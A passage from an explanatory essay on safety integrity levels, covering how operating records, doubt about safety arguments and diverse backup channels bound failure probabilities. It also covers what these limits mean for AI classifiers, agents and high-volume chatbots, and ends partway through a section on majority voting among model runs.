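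They also require the inputs in the new application to have exactly the same distribution as those in the record. Their example is software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The previous users never sent that combination, but the new application occasionally does, and the safety function then stops working.

A simple calculation shows why they are so strict. Suppose that software handled n demands without failure in its old use, and that a fraction q of the demands in its new use are of a kind it never met before. It might fail on every one of those, so the best limit on its failure probability is about

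3/n + q

If one demand in a million is new, the limit can't be lower than 10⁻⁶, however long the record. To claim 10⁻⁹, engineers would have to know the new application well enough to rule out surprises at that level. Better knowledge of how the program works could justify a lower limit, but the operating hours would then be only part of the evidence.

The record must also include every failure. If staff notice only one dangerous failure in ten, the true rate could be ten times higher than the rate the formula gives. Ladkin and Littlewood add that one failure can hide another, and that the hidden one must be counted too.

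Some software with a memory still meets these conditions. For example, a program that reacts to a rapid rise in temperature has to remember recent readings, but if it starts afresh after each sequence of readings, engineers can treat the whole sequence as one input. Many nuclear protection systems work in roughly this way.

### Thirty years of railway signalling

Railways have used SIL 4 computers long enough to provide some evidence. In *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, Short (2019) estimated how many hours this equipment had run and how often it had failed dangerously from any cause, including design faults. Most of his figures are for interlockings, the systems that stop signals and points from setting up conflicting routes for trains.

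| Equipment | Basis of the estimate | Equipment hours |
|---|---|---|
| European train control units on trains | 12,950 vehicles under contract by 2018; one third of the total hours | 3.0 × 10⁸ |
| SSI interlockings | About 750 by 2007, the first in 1985 | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| Westrace interlockings | More than 1,200 applications by 2014 | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| LockTrac L90 interlockings | About 400, inferred from 20,000 signals | 0.6 × 10⁸ |
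| Elektra interlockings | 310 by 2016, the first in 1989 | 0.5 × 10⁸ |
| Total | | 7.1 × 10⁸ |

Short counted a third of the hours for the trains because they don't run all day and some may not have had the equipment yet. For the interlockings, he assumed that the number in use grew steadily up to the date of each source and then stayed constant. Some of the designs are older than the European standards, but he argues that those standards codified what good engineers were already doing.

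He knew of no accident caused by a dangerous failure of a SIL 4 signalling system, and he was confident that such an accident would have become public. Zero accidents would give a rate of zero, so he followed a common convention and assumed one:

1 ÷ (7.1 × 10⁸) = 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per equipment hour

Short regards this as a cautious upper limit, but its confidence level is only about 63%, because a record of this length would contain no accident 37% of the time if the true rate were 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. The 95% limit is three times as high, at 4.2 × 10⁻⁹.

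The standards set limits on dangerous failures, and most of these don't end in an accident. A signal may wrongly show green when no other train is near. Railways don't publish enough data on such failures, so Short borrowed a ratio from another kind of incident, in which a train passes a signal at danger. In Britain from 1992 to 2001, just over 200 potentially dangerous incidents of this kind happened each year, and four led to accidents, or about one in 500. He took the ratio for signalling failures to be somewhere between 100 and 1,000, rounded the accident rate to 10⁻⁹, and arrived at

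10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per equipment hour

This is the SIL 2 band. Using the 95% limit for accidents would raise the range to between 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ and 4.2 × 10⁻⁶, which extends into SIL 1.

The ratio is the weakest step. It rests on only four accidents, so chance alone could put it anywhere between about 200 and 1,800. Signalling failures could also lead to accidents more often than passed red signals do, because a driver who passes a red signal has often begun to brake, whereas one who sees a false green has no reason to slow down. If so, there would have been fewer signalling failures than Short inferred. On the other hand, a false green that nobody sees leaves no evidence, so there could also have been more.

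Short had heard first-hand of "two or three" dangerous failures, one of them during testing before the system entered service. If these were the only ones, and they happened in the equipment he counted, the rate would be about 3 or 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, well within the SIL 4 band. But there is little reason to think one engineer would have heard of every dangerous failure.

His result is roughly the lowest limit that the published hours can support. The true rate could be much lower, so the result doesn't show that SIL 4 equipment performs like SIL 2 equipment. To see how better data might change the limit, he assumed that the real interlocking hours were twice his total and that each interlocking had 25 remote control units and 25 axle counter evaluators, which detect trains by counting wheels. Keeping the assumed 500 dangerous failures, he got about 10⁻⁸ per hour, the upper edge of SIL 4.

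Short calls this a conjecture. About 97% of its hours come from the remote units and axle counters, for which he had no figures. The rate also falls partly because he now counts many small boxes instead of one interlocking, and an hour of an axle counter is not equivalent to an hour of a system that controls a whole station.

Even the original total combines five products. Elektra alone has about 5 × 10⁷ hours, which puts an upper bound of 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour on its accident rate at 95% confidence. This bound is over forty times Short's combined figure. A railway buying one system needs to know about that system and the version of its software now on sale.

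### The aviation record

Civil aviation has a longer record. Daniels and Tudor report that about 27,000 commercial jets were in service in 2021. In nearly 30 years, no aircraft had been lost on a passenger flight because software written to DO-178B or its successor, DO-178C, failed to meet its requirements. They conclude that following these guidelines has been sufficient.

If each jet flies 3,000 hours a year, the whole fleet accumulates about 8 × 10⁷ hours annually and would need 37 years to reach 3 × 10⁹ hours. That total is attainable, but the fleet consists of many types with different software, and a new type starts with no hours.

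The record also depends on what counts as a failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software pushed the nose down after a sensor failed. Daniels and Tudor don't count these crashes because the software did what its requirements specified, and they name faulty requirements as the main remaining problem. IEC 61508 counts specification mistakes as systematic failures, so a comparable record for a safety function would have to include them.

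Littlewood and Strigini are impressed by the record, but they want proof that most systems reached 10⁻⁹ and that the guidelines were the reason. With such proof, one could estimate how likely the same methods are to succeed on the next aircraft. They expect that, based on this estimate alone, the chance of a catastrophic failure during the aircraft type's lifetime would almost certainly be too high. Evidence from testing and operation would then be needed to reduce it.

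## How does doubt about a safety argument limit the number it supports?

Calculation can produce failure probabilities far smaller than any test could show. Suppose that a program checks whether two large files are identical by computing a 128-bit checksum of each and comparing the checksums. If a file is equally likely to get any of the 2¹²⁸ possible checksums, two different files match by chance with probability

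2⁻¹²⁸ ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹

The arithmetic is right, but it may not describe the program. A programmer may have kept only the first 32 bits of each checksum to save space, or someone may know how to build a second file with the same checksum. Both are unlikely in a careful project, but no engineer could justify putting the odds of either anywhere near 10⁻³⁹.

### The worst case

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, work out what such doubt does to a claim. Their assessor makes a single statement: with confidence 1 − x, the PFD is at most y. The remaining x is the assessor's doubt. If the claim is true, the PFD could still be as high as y, and if it is false, the PFD could be as high as 1. Taking the worst value in each case gives

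chance of failure on the next demand ≤ (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

This is the chance the assessor should assign, averaged over what the assessor doesn't know. The true PFD is a fixed number and may well be below y.

Now suppose that an engineer leaves an enormous margin for unknown weaknesses and claims only that the checksum program wrongly reports a match with probability at most 10⁻¹⁵. That is more than 10²³ times the calculated figure. If the doubt about even this claim is one in a thousand, the bound is

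10⁻³ + 10⁻¹⁵ − 10⁻¹⁸ ≈ 0.001000000000001

Going back to 2⁻¹²⁸ would change only the last digit. For the argument to support 10⁻⁹, x would have to be just under 10⁻⁹, meaning that at most one in a billion equally convincing arguments could have a false conclusion.

Bishop and colleagues were testing reasoning they had seen in the assessment of Sizewell B. The assessors seemed at one stage to argue that because they were reasonably confident of a PFD below 10⁻⁴, they could safely treat 10⁻³ as certain. By the formula, this works only if they were at least 99.91% confident in 10⁻⁴. Bishop and colleagues call the result disappointing and doubt that it is useful in practice until there is some evidence from operation.

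It would be a mistake to apply the 10⁻³ afresh to every comparison. The doubt concerns one fact about the program, which stays the same however often anyone runs it. Over a billion comparisons of different files, the chance of at least one false match is therefore at most about

10⁻³ + 10⁹ × 10⁻¹⁵ = 0.001001

The expected number of false matches could still be as high as a million, because in the worst case a bad program fails every time.

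### How often arguments are wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, reach a similar formula from a different problem, the risk of global catastrophes. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument about it is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A risk report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. Suppose this figure is 10⁻⁹, the chance that the argument is flawed is 10⁻³, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 10⁻³. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over 10⁻⁶, about a thousand times the reported figure.

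Setting P(X | not A) to 1 in Ord and colleagues' formula gives the x + y − xy bound, except that x is now the chance that the argument is flawed instead of the chance that the claim is false. The chance of a flawed argument is usually larger, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

Their evidence for a flaw rate of 10⁻³ or more comes mostly from outside engineering. Cokol and colleagues, whom they cite, found that journals had retracted 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ of the papers in a large biomedical database, and estimated that the rate would be between 10⁻³ and 10⁻² if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, largely from rounding and copying.

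None of these figures measures how often safety arguments fail, and all of them are from 2008 or earlier. Assessors probably check a safety case more thoroughly than reviewers check a typical paper, but a safety case can have many more steps. Ord and colleagues count about 30 in an analysis of whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, could destroy the Earth. If each step had a 10⁻⁴ chance of error, the whole argument would be wrong about 0.3% of the time. The evidence makes 10⁻³ a reasonable working figure but gives no support to 10⁻⁹.

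"Probing the Improbable" suggests looking for flaws separately in the theory, the model and the calculation. When matching checksums are used to show that two files are identical, the theory is the mathematics of how checksums spread over the possible values, the model includes the assumption that nobody chose the files to match, and the calculation includes the program that computes the checksums. A model can fail even when experts understand the theory well. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

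Other flaws turn out to be harmless. The collider analysis put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, and the machine had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but any observers would find that their own planet had survived. After correcting for this, they got a lower limit of 10⁻¹² per year. Burns and Littlewood describe a flaw in the timing analysis for CAN, a network that connects a car's electronics. Researchers published a proof for the analysis in 1994, and manufacturers used the analysis for at least 20 million cars before anyone found the flaw in 2007. The flaw could make the analysis too optimistic, but it would not have caused missed deadlines.

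A second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the doubt. In their safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, Giddings and Mangano argue that any black holes it made would evaporate, that any that did not evaporate could not lose their electric charge, and that even if they were stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter or black holes like these would already have destroyed certain stars. If three independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the probability that all three are wrong is 10⁻⁹.

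The published analysis gives no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave one of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. The paper objects that this figure does not address how likely the estimate is to be flawed. If each argument had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, it would take fourteen independent arguments to support that number.

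### If the claim is false

The x + y − xy bound assumes that a system always fails if the claim about it is false. That is usually far too pessimistic. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, replace the 1 with q, the highest failure probability that the assessor considers possible:

chance of failure on the next demand ≤ (1 − x) × y + x × q

If we are 99% confident that the failure probability is no worse than 10⁻⁹, and certain that it is no worse than 10⁻³, the bound is about 10⁻⁵. This is a thousand times lower than if we assumed certain failure whenever the 10⁻⁹ claim is wrong, but still 10,000 times higher than the claim.

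For the checksum program, with x = 10⁻³, supporting 10⁻⁹ requires a q of about 10⁻⁶. Whether that is reasonable depends on what might be wrong. If the program keeps only 32 bits, two different files match with probability 2⁻³², or 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of this mistake adds 2.3 × 10⁻¹³ to the total failure probability. If someone supplies a file built to match, the program is certain to fail, so a one-in-a-million chance of that adds 10⁻⁶. An engineer who needs 10⁻⁹ should therefore worry more about who can supply the files than about the number of bits.

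The same distinction explains why people can rely on very small probabilities in a lottery, an example Ord and colleagues mention. The organizers may have made a mistake, or even rigged the draw, but neither makes a particular stranger's ticket much more likely to win. A flaw in a safety argument, however, usually does make the failure more likely.

Finding q takes evidence that doesn't depend on the main argument. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, calls this a backup claim. He imagines that 90% of new airliner types have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, while the other 10% have a probability of 10⁻². A passenger on a new type then accepts a risk of up to about 10⁻³. If other evidence guaranteed a probability of at most 10⁻⁴ even for the bad types, the risk would fall to about 10⁻⁵. This evidence would be unnecessary if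 everyone were certain of the 10⁻⁷, but Strigini observes that regulators like to see it, and he thinks they are right.

The percentages are invented. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini want companies and regulators to find out how often and how badly safety claims have been wrong.

### Failure-free operation

In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a set of beliefs and adjusts them as evidence arrives. Each demand the system handles successfully makes it less likely that the system is very unreliable. Conservative Bayesian inference considers every set of starting beliefs that fits the assessor's statement and uses the one that gives the worst result.

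Bishop and colleagues prove that the worst starting belief still has only two possible values for the PFD. It is y with probability 1 − x, and some larger value z with probability x. A system with a PFD of z survives n demands with probability (1 − z)ⁿ, so after n demands without a failure, the chance that the next one fails is

[(1 − x) × y(1 − y)ⁿ + x × z(1 − z)ⁿ] ÷ [(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ + x(1 − z)ⁿ]

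The worst z is no longer 1, because a system that always failed would have failed already. If z is very small, on the other hand, it adds little risk. When x is small and y is tiny, the worst value is about 1/n, and the bound is approximately

y + x ÷ (2.718 × n)

For the checksum program, with y = 10⁻¹⁵ and x = 10⁻³, this gives:

| Comparisons without a failure | Worst-case chance that the next one fails |
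|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻³ |
| 100 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 370,000 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 370 billion | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Without any prior argument, a test needs 3 billion failure-free demands to show a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ at 95% confidence. Here 370,000 are enough, although the two results are not quite the same kind of statement. The reduction comes entirely from the engineer's prior confidence of 99.9%. If that prior confidence were only 90%, the test would need about 40 million demands.

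If an hour of continuous running could count as one demand, 100 units could complete 370,000 hours in about five months. But Bishop and colleagues leave failure rates for later work, and an hour is a poor substitute for a demand if the system carries information over from one hour to the next.

Testers can easily meet the usual conditions (realistic demands and a complete record of failures) when they run the checksum program on ordinary files. They can generate 370,000 pairs of different files and check whether the program reports a match. That would expose a gross mistake, such as comparing a checksum with itself. But the test contains no file that someone built to cause a false match, so it can't measure the chance of meeting one. If that chance is one in a million, the bound stays near 10⁻⁶ however long the test lasts.

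No amount of successful operation can bring the bound below y, because the assessor never said how likely the PFD is to be smaller than y. This matters when the original claim is modest. With 99% confidence in a PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁴, the bound after 1,000 failure-free demands is 5.04 × 10⁻⁴. If the assessor also believes beforehand that the system has a 90% chance of containing no faults, the bound falls to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. For the checksum program, this belief would make almost no difference, since y is negligible and nearly all the risk comes from x.

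The worst-case starting belief also depends on the question, because the belief that is most pessimistic about the next demand may not be the most pessimistic about the next million. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will keep operating without failure.

### A second channel that may be perfect

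Littlewood's calculation for a system like Sizewell B multiplied the software's PFD by the chance that a simple backup was imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show when this is valid. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail. Channel B is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long anyone uses it. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect, so

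P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

Two fallible channels tend to fail on the same difficult demands, but perfection is a property of a channel's design, so it doesn't vary from one demand to the next. If the probability that channel A fails and the probability that channel B is imperfect are both known, learning that A has failed gives no information about whether B is perfect.

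In practice assessors have only beliefs about those probabilities, and a single discovery could change both. For example, they might learn that the engineers had misunderstood what the plant needed. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared mistakes into one probability, C, and assume that the system then always fails:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

Littlewood and Rushby consider 10⁻⁵ plausible for C and 10⁻³ for each of the two channels. Adding C to the product of the channel figures gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would reduce the product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. British assessors often set a claim limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, which Littlewood and Rushby interpret as a doubt of type C that never goes away. A claim of 10⁻⁹ requires showing that C is smaller than 10⁻⁹, which is as hard as showing the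 same for x.

If both files are available, a very short program that compares them byte by byte could serve as a second channel for the checksum program. A false match would then get through only if both programs reported one. After 1,000 failure-free tests, the bound for the checksum program is 3.7 × 10⁻⁷. Adding the one-in-a-million chance of a file built to match raises it to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. If the chance that the second program is imperfect is 10⁻³, multiplying the two figures gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁹, which is close to the target after very little testing. But if both programs read the same outdated copy of a file, both will report a match, and neither the tests nor a proof of the second program would reveal the error.

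The 10⁻³ figure for imperfection has to cover everything that could be wrong with a mathematical proof of the second program. Littlewood and Rushby allow 10⁻⁴ for the risk that the proof software accepts something false, and most of the rest for mistakes in the specification and for gaps between the verified model and the running program. These allowances are expert judgements. They also note that researchers found flaws in most of a number of specifications written in Z, a mathematical notation, when they checked them with software. Some functions also have no simple version. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that a guard for an AI perception system may itself need AI.

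An assessor may be unable to account for every link between the two doubts in C. In *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) calculate what the assessor can still claim without assuming anything about how the doubts are linked. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that A's PFD is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that B's chance of imperfection is below 10⁻². In the worst case, the two 5% doubts coincide, and the chance of failure on the next demand is about 0.05. Yet the same beliefs justify at least 90% confidence that the system's PFD is below 10⁻⁷. The 0.05 figure is so much higher because it is an average, and almost all of it comes from the few cases in which the assessor is badly wrong.

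The average improves greatly if the assessor can rule out the extremes. With certainty that A's PFD is below 10⁻³ and B's chance of imperfection below 10⁻¹, the formula of Littlewood and Povyakalo gives about 5 × 10⁻⁶. (Their paper prints 10⁻⁵ because one term in the example is a hundred times too large, an error on the safe side.)

For missed deadlines, Burns and Littlewood argue that the two doubts are independent. Engineers measure how long channel A's programs take, but calculate the times for channel B from the code and a model of the processor. Burns and Littlewood put B's chance of imperfection below 10⁻³ and conclude that a real system could miss fewer than 10⁻⁷ deadlines per hour, the upper edge of the SIL 3 band. However, they let the two analyses share some pessimistic assumptions, such as that all programs start at the same moment. Chen and colleagues refuted a probabilistic version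 of that assumption, so it would be prudent to make some allowance for C even here.

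## What do the bands say about AI systems that produce many outputs?

Developers of AI systems usually report errors per image, per answer or per task, but the SIL bands limit dangerous failures per demand or per hour. To convert one to the other, someone has to decide which errors are dangerous, count the outputs, and find out how often errors occur together. These steps can change the result by a factor of a thousand or more, so a measured error rate alone gives little information about safety.

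### Which errors are dangerous

A system can do what its developers intended and still be unsafe. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example of an automated car that has to get into the right lane before a turn. A safety requirement for the same car is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A simple accuracy figure for lane changes would count a missed turn as an error even if it endangered nobody, and would count reaching the right lane as a success even if the car made a motorcyclist brake hard enough to violate the safety requirement.

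A chatbot's output can also be dangerous without being wrong, as with accurate instructions for making a poison. An error such as a wrong date for a battle rarely hurts anybody.

The failure rate also depends on how missing outputs are counted. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, planned to give 2,000 tasks to a model from Meta. They could score 635 of them, and the model failed one (0.16%). But 1,352 replies were empty, possibly because the test's settings limited each reply to 160 tokens (short pieces of text). If empty replies count as failures, the rate is about 68%. Empty replies are tolerable in a machine that stops safely when no answer arrives, but not in an alarm that depends on an answer.

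The most useful unit for a failure probability is usually the event in which someone relies on the system. For a camera that detects warning signs, this is the whole approach to a sign, which may include a dozen images. For a program that screens bank transfers, it is one transfer. A system that controls something continuously needs a failure rate per hour.

### Does an AI system need its own SIL?

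Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that analysts can set a SIL for an AI system in the usual way. The hazard analysis treats the controller as a black box, so the level depends on what happens when it fails, not on its internal design. A nursing robot that gives out medicine would need a SIL, but a system that only assists a person normally wouldn't need one if that person can always override it.

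AI systems differ from ordinary software in how engineers show that they meet the level. With ordinary software, careful development is supposed to make systematic failures negligible, so the calculation leaves them out. A trained model will make some mistakes however carefully its developers work. Braband and Schäbe therefore count those mistakes toward the limit on random failures. For a SIL 1 function with a PFD limit of 0.1, they suggest allowing 0.05 for the hardware and 0.05 for the AI. They then split the AI's share equally between wrong classifications and the risk that the training sample gave misleading estimates.

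Their example is a program that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using one measured quantity, which follows a bell curve within each group. For the program to missort at most 2.5% of the "left" objects, the boundary must be about two standard deviations from that group's average. If the SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁴ were divided in the same proportions, the boundary would have to be about four standard deviations away, and an error probability of 10⁻⁹ would require six.

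These figures are right only if the bell curve still holds that far from the average. Suppose the sensor sticks at its highest reading once in a million measurements. This would not noticeably change a 2.5% error rate, but it is a thousand times the 10⁻⁹ limit. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because it assumes that the true distribution is known. Nobody knows the true distribution for a neural network that processes photographs.

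Khlaaf objects to any use of hardware methods for AI systems. Those methods were developed for parts that break at random, but AI systems, like other software, fail because of their design. She argues that measuring such failures as if they were random is not feasible and doesn't help find the design problems behind them.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives a partial answer. A trained network always gives the same output for the same image, so its mistakes are systematic. But nobody knows which images will arrive next, and if the mix of images is stable, the network has a definite probability of failing on the next one. Ladkin defended failure probabilities for ordinary software in much the same way.

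The failure probability then depends on both the network and its surroundings. A detector that misses 10% of signs in summer might miss 40% in snow without any change to the network. To address this problem, Khlaaf proposes that developers define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, before they assess its risks. General-purpose models don't have one, and she considers their safety intractable to evaluate because they have so many possible uses. An engineer can state a failure probability for a sign detector at airports in daylight, but a chatbot's failure probability has no clear meaning until someone specifies who is using it and what they are asking.

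### From missed images to a missed sign

Pai converts a failure limit per flight hour into one per taxi operation for an aircraft emergency braking system. The system uses a camera at the front of the aircraft to detect "No Entry" signs during taxiing, and alerts the pilots when it finds one. The pilots are also looking for the signs, so a missing alert counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The safety analysis divides this limit among the parts of the system and allows for two signs per flight. The resulting probability that the detector fails to confirm a sign can be at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

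The detector examines 12 images during the approach to a sign and confirms the sign if it finds it in at least six of them. It therefore fails if it misses the sign in seven or more. If it misses each image independently with probability p, the chance of failure is

P(7 or more misses) = sum over k = 7 to 12 of C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. For p = 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the total is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. This is a quarter of the limit. The detector would just reach the limit at p = 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin.

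A network that misses one image in ten would not qualify even for SIL 1, but the complete detector's failure probability, treated as a PFD, would be in the SIL 4 band. The network could miss about 17% of images and still meet the limit if five detections were enough to confirm a sign, but only about 8% if the detector needed seven. Requiring fewer detections would also cause more false alarms, which Pai leaves for later work.

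Nearly all of the improvement depends on the images being independent, and Pai concedes that they are not. They show the same sign from the same aircraft, a fraction of a second apart. In the extreme case, the network either finds the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12. The detector then fails on 10% of approaches, which is 500 times the limit.

A much smaller dependence is enough to cause trouble. Suppose that the network normally misses 9.9% of images, but that glare from the sun hides the sign completely on one approach in 1,000. The average miss rate is

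0.999 × 0.099 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.0999

so the network still meets its requirement of 0.1. But the detector fails on every approach with glare, which alone contributes 10⁻³. The total is about 1.05 × 10⁻³, five times the limit.

Pai defends the independence assumption on the grounds that it serves only to set the requirements. Engineers must then verify the detector with realistic sequences of images, against both the limit for single images and the limit for the whole sequence. This rule is sensible, but it means that most of the evidence must come from the test on whole sequences. To show a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence, testers would need 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign. The limit of 0.1 per image is a useful design target, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that the aircraft function is good enough.

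Pai also calculates that the network's own test needs 26,393 independent images for a 99.9% chance that the measured error rate is within 0.012 of the true one. Taking 12 images from each of 2,200 approaches would give about that number, but they wouldn't be independent. The required number grows with the inverse square of the tolerance. Measuring an error rate to within 10⁻⁹ by this formula would take 3.8 × 10¹⁸ images, about a billion times more than the failure-free trials needed to show that the rate is below 10⁻⁹.

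### How close measured error rates come to the floor

In *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) compared the SIL limits with the error rates of the best image classifiers. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, these classifiers were wrong about 1% of the time even when allowed five guesses per image. At that rate, a classifier processing 30 camera images a second would make about 1,080 errors an hour. They add that a classifier that fails once in 10⁸ images is still unusable in a car whose limit is one failure in 10⁹.

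Pai's example shows why that comparison can be too strict, since a system that combines images may tolerate a much worse classifier. Goldman and Tsotsos make the stronger point that researchers typically collect test images by choosing categories and searching the internet for pictures of each, which doesn't give a random sample of what a camera will see in use. Classifiers performed much worse on new test sets, even when researchers assembled them the same way as the originals.

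Goldman and Tsotsos are less convincing when they ask whether a billion test images could be enough if 10²⁰ different images are possible. If the sample is truly random, three million images without an error support an upper limit of 10⁻⁶ on the error rate at 95% confidence, however many images are possible. The difficulty is getting a random sample. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that all the X-rays from one hospital in a year might count as a random sample, provided that its X-rays don't change much from year to year. The result would then apply only to that hospital.

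Bhardwaj and colleagues report error rates from 2026. Their tasks came from retail and finance, such as adding up an order, applying a refund policy or checking a name against a watchlist. Ordinary code scored the answers, so no AI judge could add mistakes.

| Model | Tasks scored | Failures | PFD band with the same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-small-24b | 6,000 | 39.4% | None |
| grok-4.5 | 1,901 | 1.74% | SIL 1 |
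| muse-spark-1.2 (Meta) | 635 | 0.16%, excluding empty replies | SIL 2 |

The last column compares only failure rates. None of these models carried out a safety function, and a SIL requires much more than a low failure rate. The failure rate of grok-4.5 is about 1,700 times the floor of 10⁻⁵ per demand. The rate for Meta's model is about 160 times the floor, but that estimate is based on a single failure, and its 95% upper limit is about 0.75%. Models may fail much less often on easier tasks, but demonstrating 10⁻⁵ would take 300,000 scored answers without a failure.

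### A chatbot with a billion replies a day

In an example with invented figures, a chatbot sends a billion replies a day. Of these, 1% contain a mistake, and one mistake in 100,000 leads to serious harm, such as when somebody takes the wrong dose of a medicine. Two in every 100 million replies are accurate but help someone do serious harm.

| Kind of reply | Probability per reply | Number per day |
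|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 10⁻² | 10,000,000 |
| Wrong and seriously harmful | 10⁻⁷ | 100 |
| Accurate but seriously harmful | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 20 |
| All seriously harmful replies | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 120 |

If the developers halved the number of mistakes, and the remaining ones were just as likely to cause harm, harmful replies would fall from 120 to 70 a day. Eliminating every mistake would still leave 20.

The same chatbot can look acceptable when measured per user and terrible when measured across all users. A user who sends 20 messages an hour receives an average of 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ harmful replies per hour of use, a rate in the SIL 1 band. A user who sends ten messages a day would receive a harmful reply about once in 2,300 years. Across all users, the chatbot produces five harmful replies an hour, which is 500,000 times the upper limit of SIL 1.

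Both calculations are correct. IEC 61508 and the aviation guidance set limits for one safety function or one aircraft, so the rate per hour of use, which describes the risk to a single user, is the closer match. A regulator who has to deal with 120 incidents a day will care more about the total. The FAA's description of a catastrophic failure similarly covers the whole life of all airplanes of a type. To produce only one harmful reply a year across the whole service, the chatbot would need a failure probability of 2.7 × 10⁻¹² per reply.

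The incidents would probably also cluster, whereas valves in different plants usually start sticking at different times. Every user talks to the same model, so if a million people ask about the same drug recall on the same day, they may all get the same wrong answer. An update can also introduce a new fault for everybody at once.

### Estimating replies that are too rare to observe

A language model's internal probabilities offer a partial way to measure the probability of replies too rare to find by sampling. The model writes one token at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole reply to a particular prompt. For example, if a harmful reply consists of 12 tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, the model will produce it with probability 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion.

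That calculation covers one exact wording. The same dangerous advice can be worded in an enormous number of ways, and adding up the probabilities of the wordings an evaluator has thought of gives only a lower limit on the total. A thousand wordings at 10⁻¹² each add up to 10⁻⁹, but the true total could be far higher.

Importance sampling deals with more of the possible wordings. The evaluator alters the model so that it gives harmful replies much more often, then weights each harmful reply by how much less likely it was under the original model. Suppose that the original model gives harmful replies with probability 10⁻⁹ and the altered one with probability 10⁻³. In 100,000 samples, the altered model produces about 100 harmful replies. If each is a million times less likely under the original model, the estimate is

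100 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 100,000 = 10⁻⁹

With the original model, the evaluator would need 3 billion samples without a harmful reply to show that the probability was no higher than 10⁻⁹. Sampling from the altered model takes fewer, but it can miss a whole category of harm. If the original model also gives another kind of harmful reply with probability 10⁻⁷, and the altered model never produces it, the estimate is about a hundred times too low, and the evaluator couldn't tell this from the sample.

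Both methods need a prompt to start from, and the most dangerous prompts are likely to be ones that nobody has tested. An evaluator might try to extrapolate from the tested prompts. Suppose the worst of 1,000 test prompts leads to a harmful reply with probability 10⁻⁶, the worst of 10,000 with probability 10⁻⁵, and the worst of 100,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10 million will do so with probability 10⁻². This estimate could be a valuable warning before release. As evidence for a very low failure rate, extrapolation has the same weakness as the curves that Butler and Finelli fitted to software repairs, because the pattern has to continue well beyond the data. It also assumes that users will write prompts like those in the test, but people who want a harmful reply will search for prompts that work.

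### Voting among model runs

If one answer is unreliable, a system can ask several times and take the majority answer. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) claim in *The Six Sigma Agent* that this reduces errors to 3.4 per million, a well-known quality target in manufacturing. Their system breaks a job into small actions and runs each action five times, using cheap language models that each get about 5% of actions wrong. It groups answers with similar meanings and chooses from the largest group. If the vote is too divided, it adds runs, up to a total of 13.

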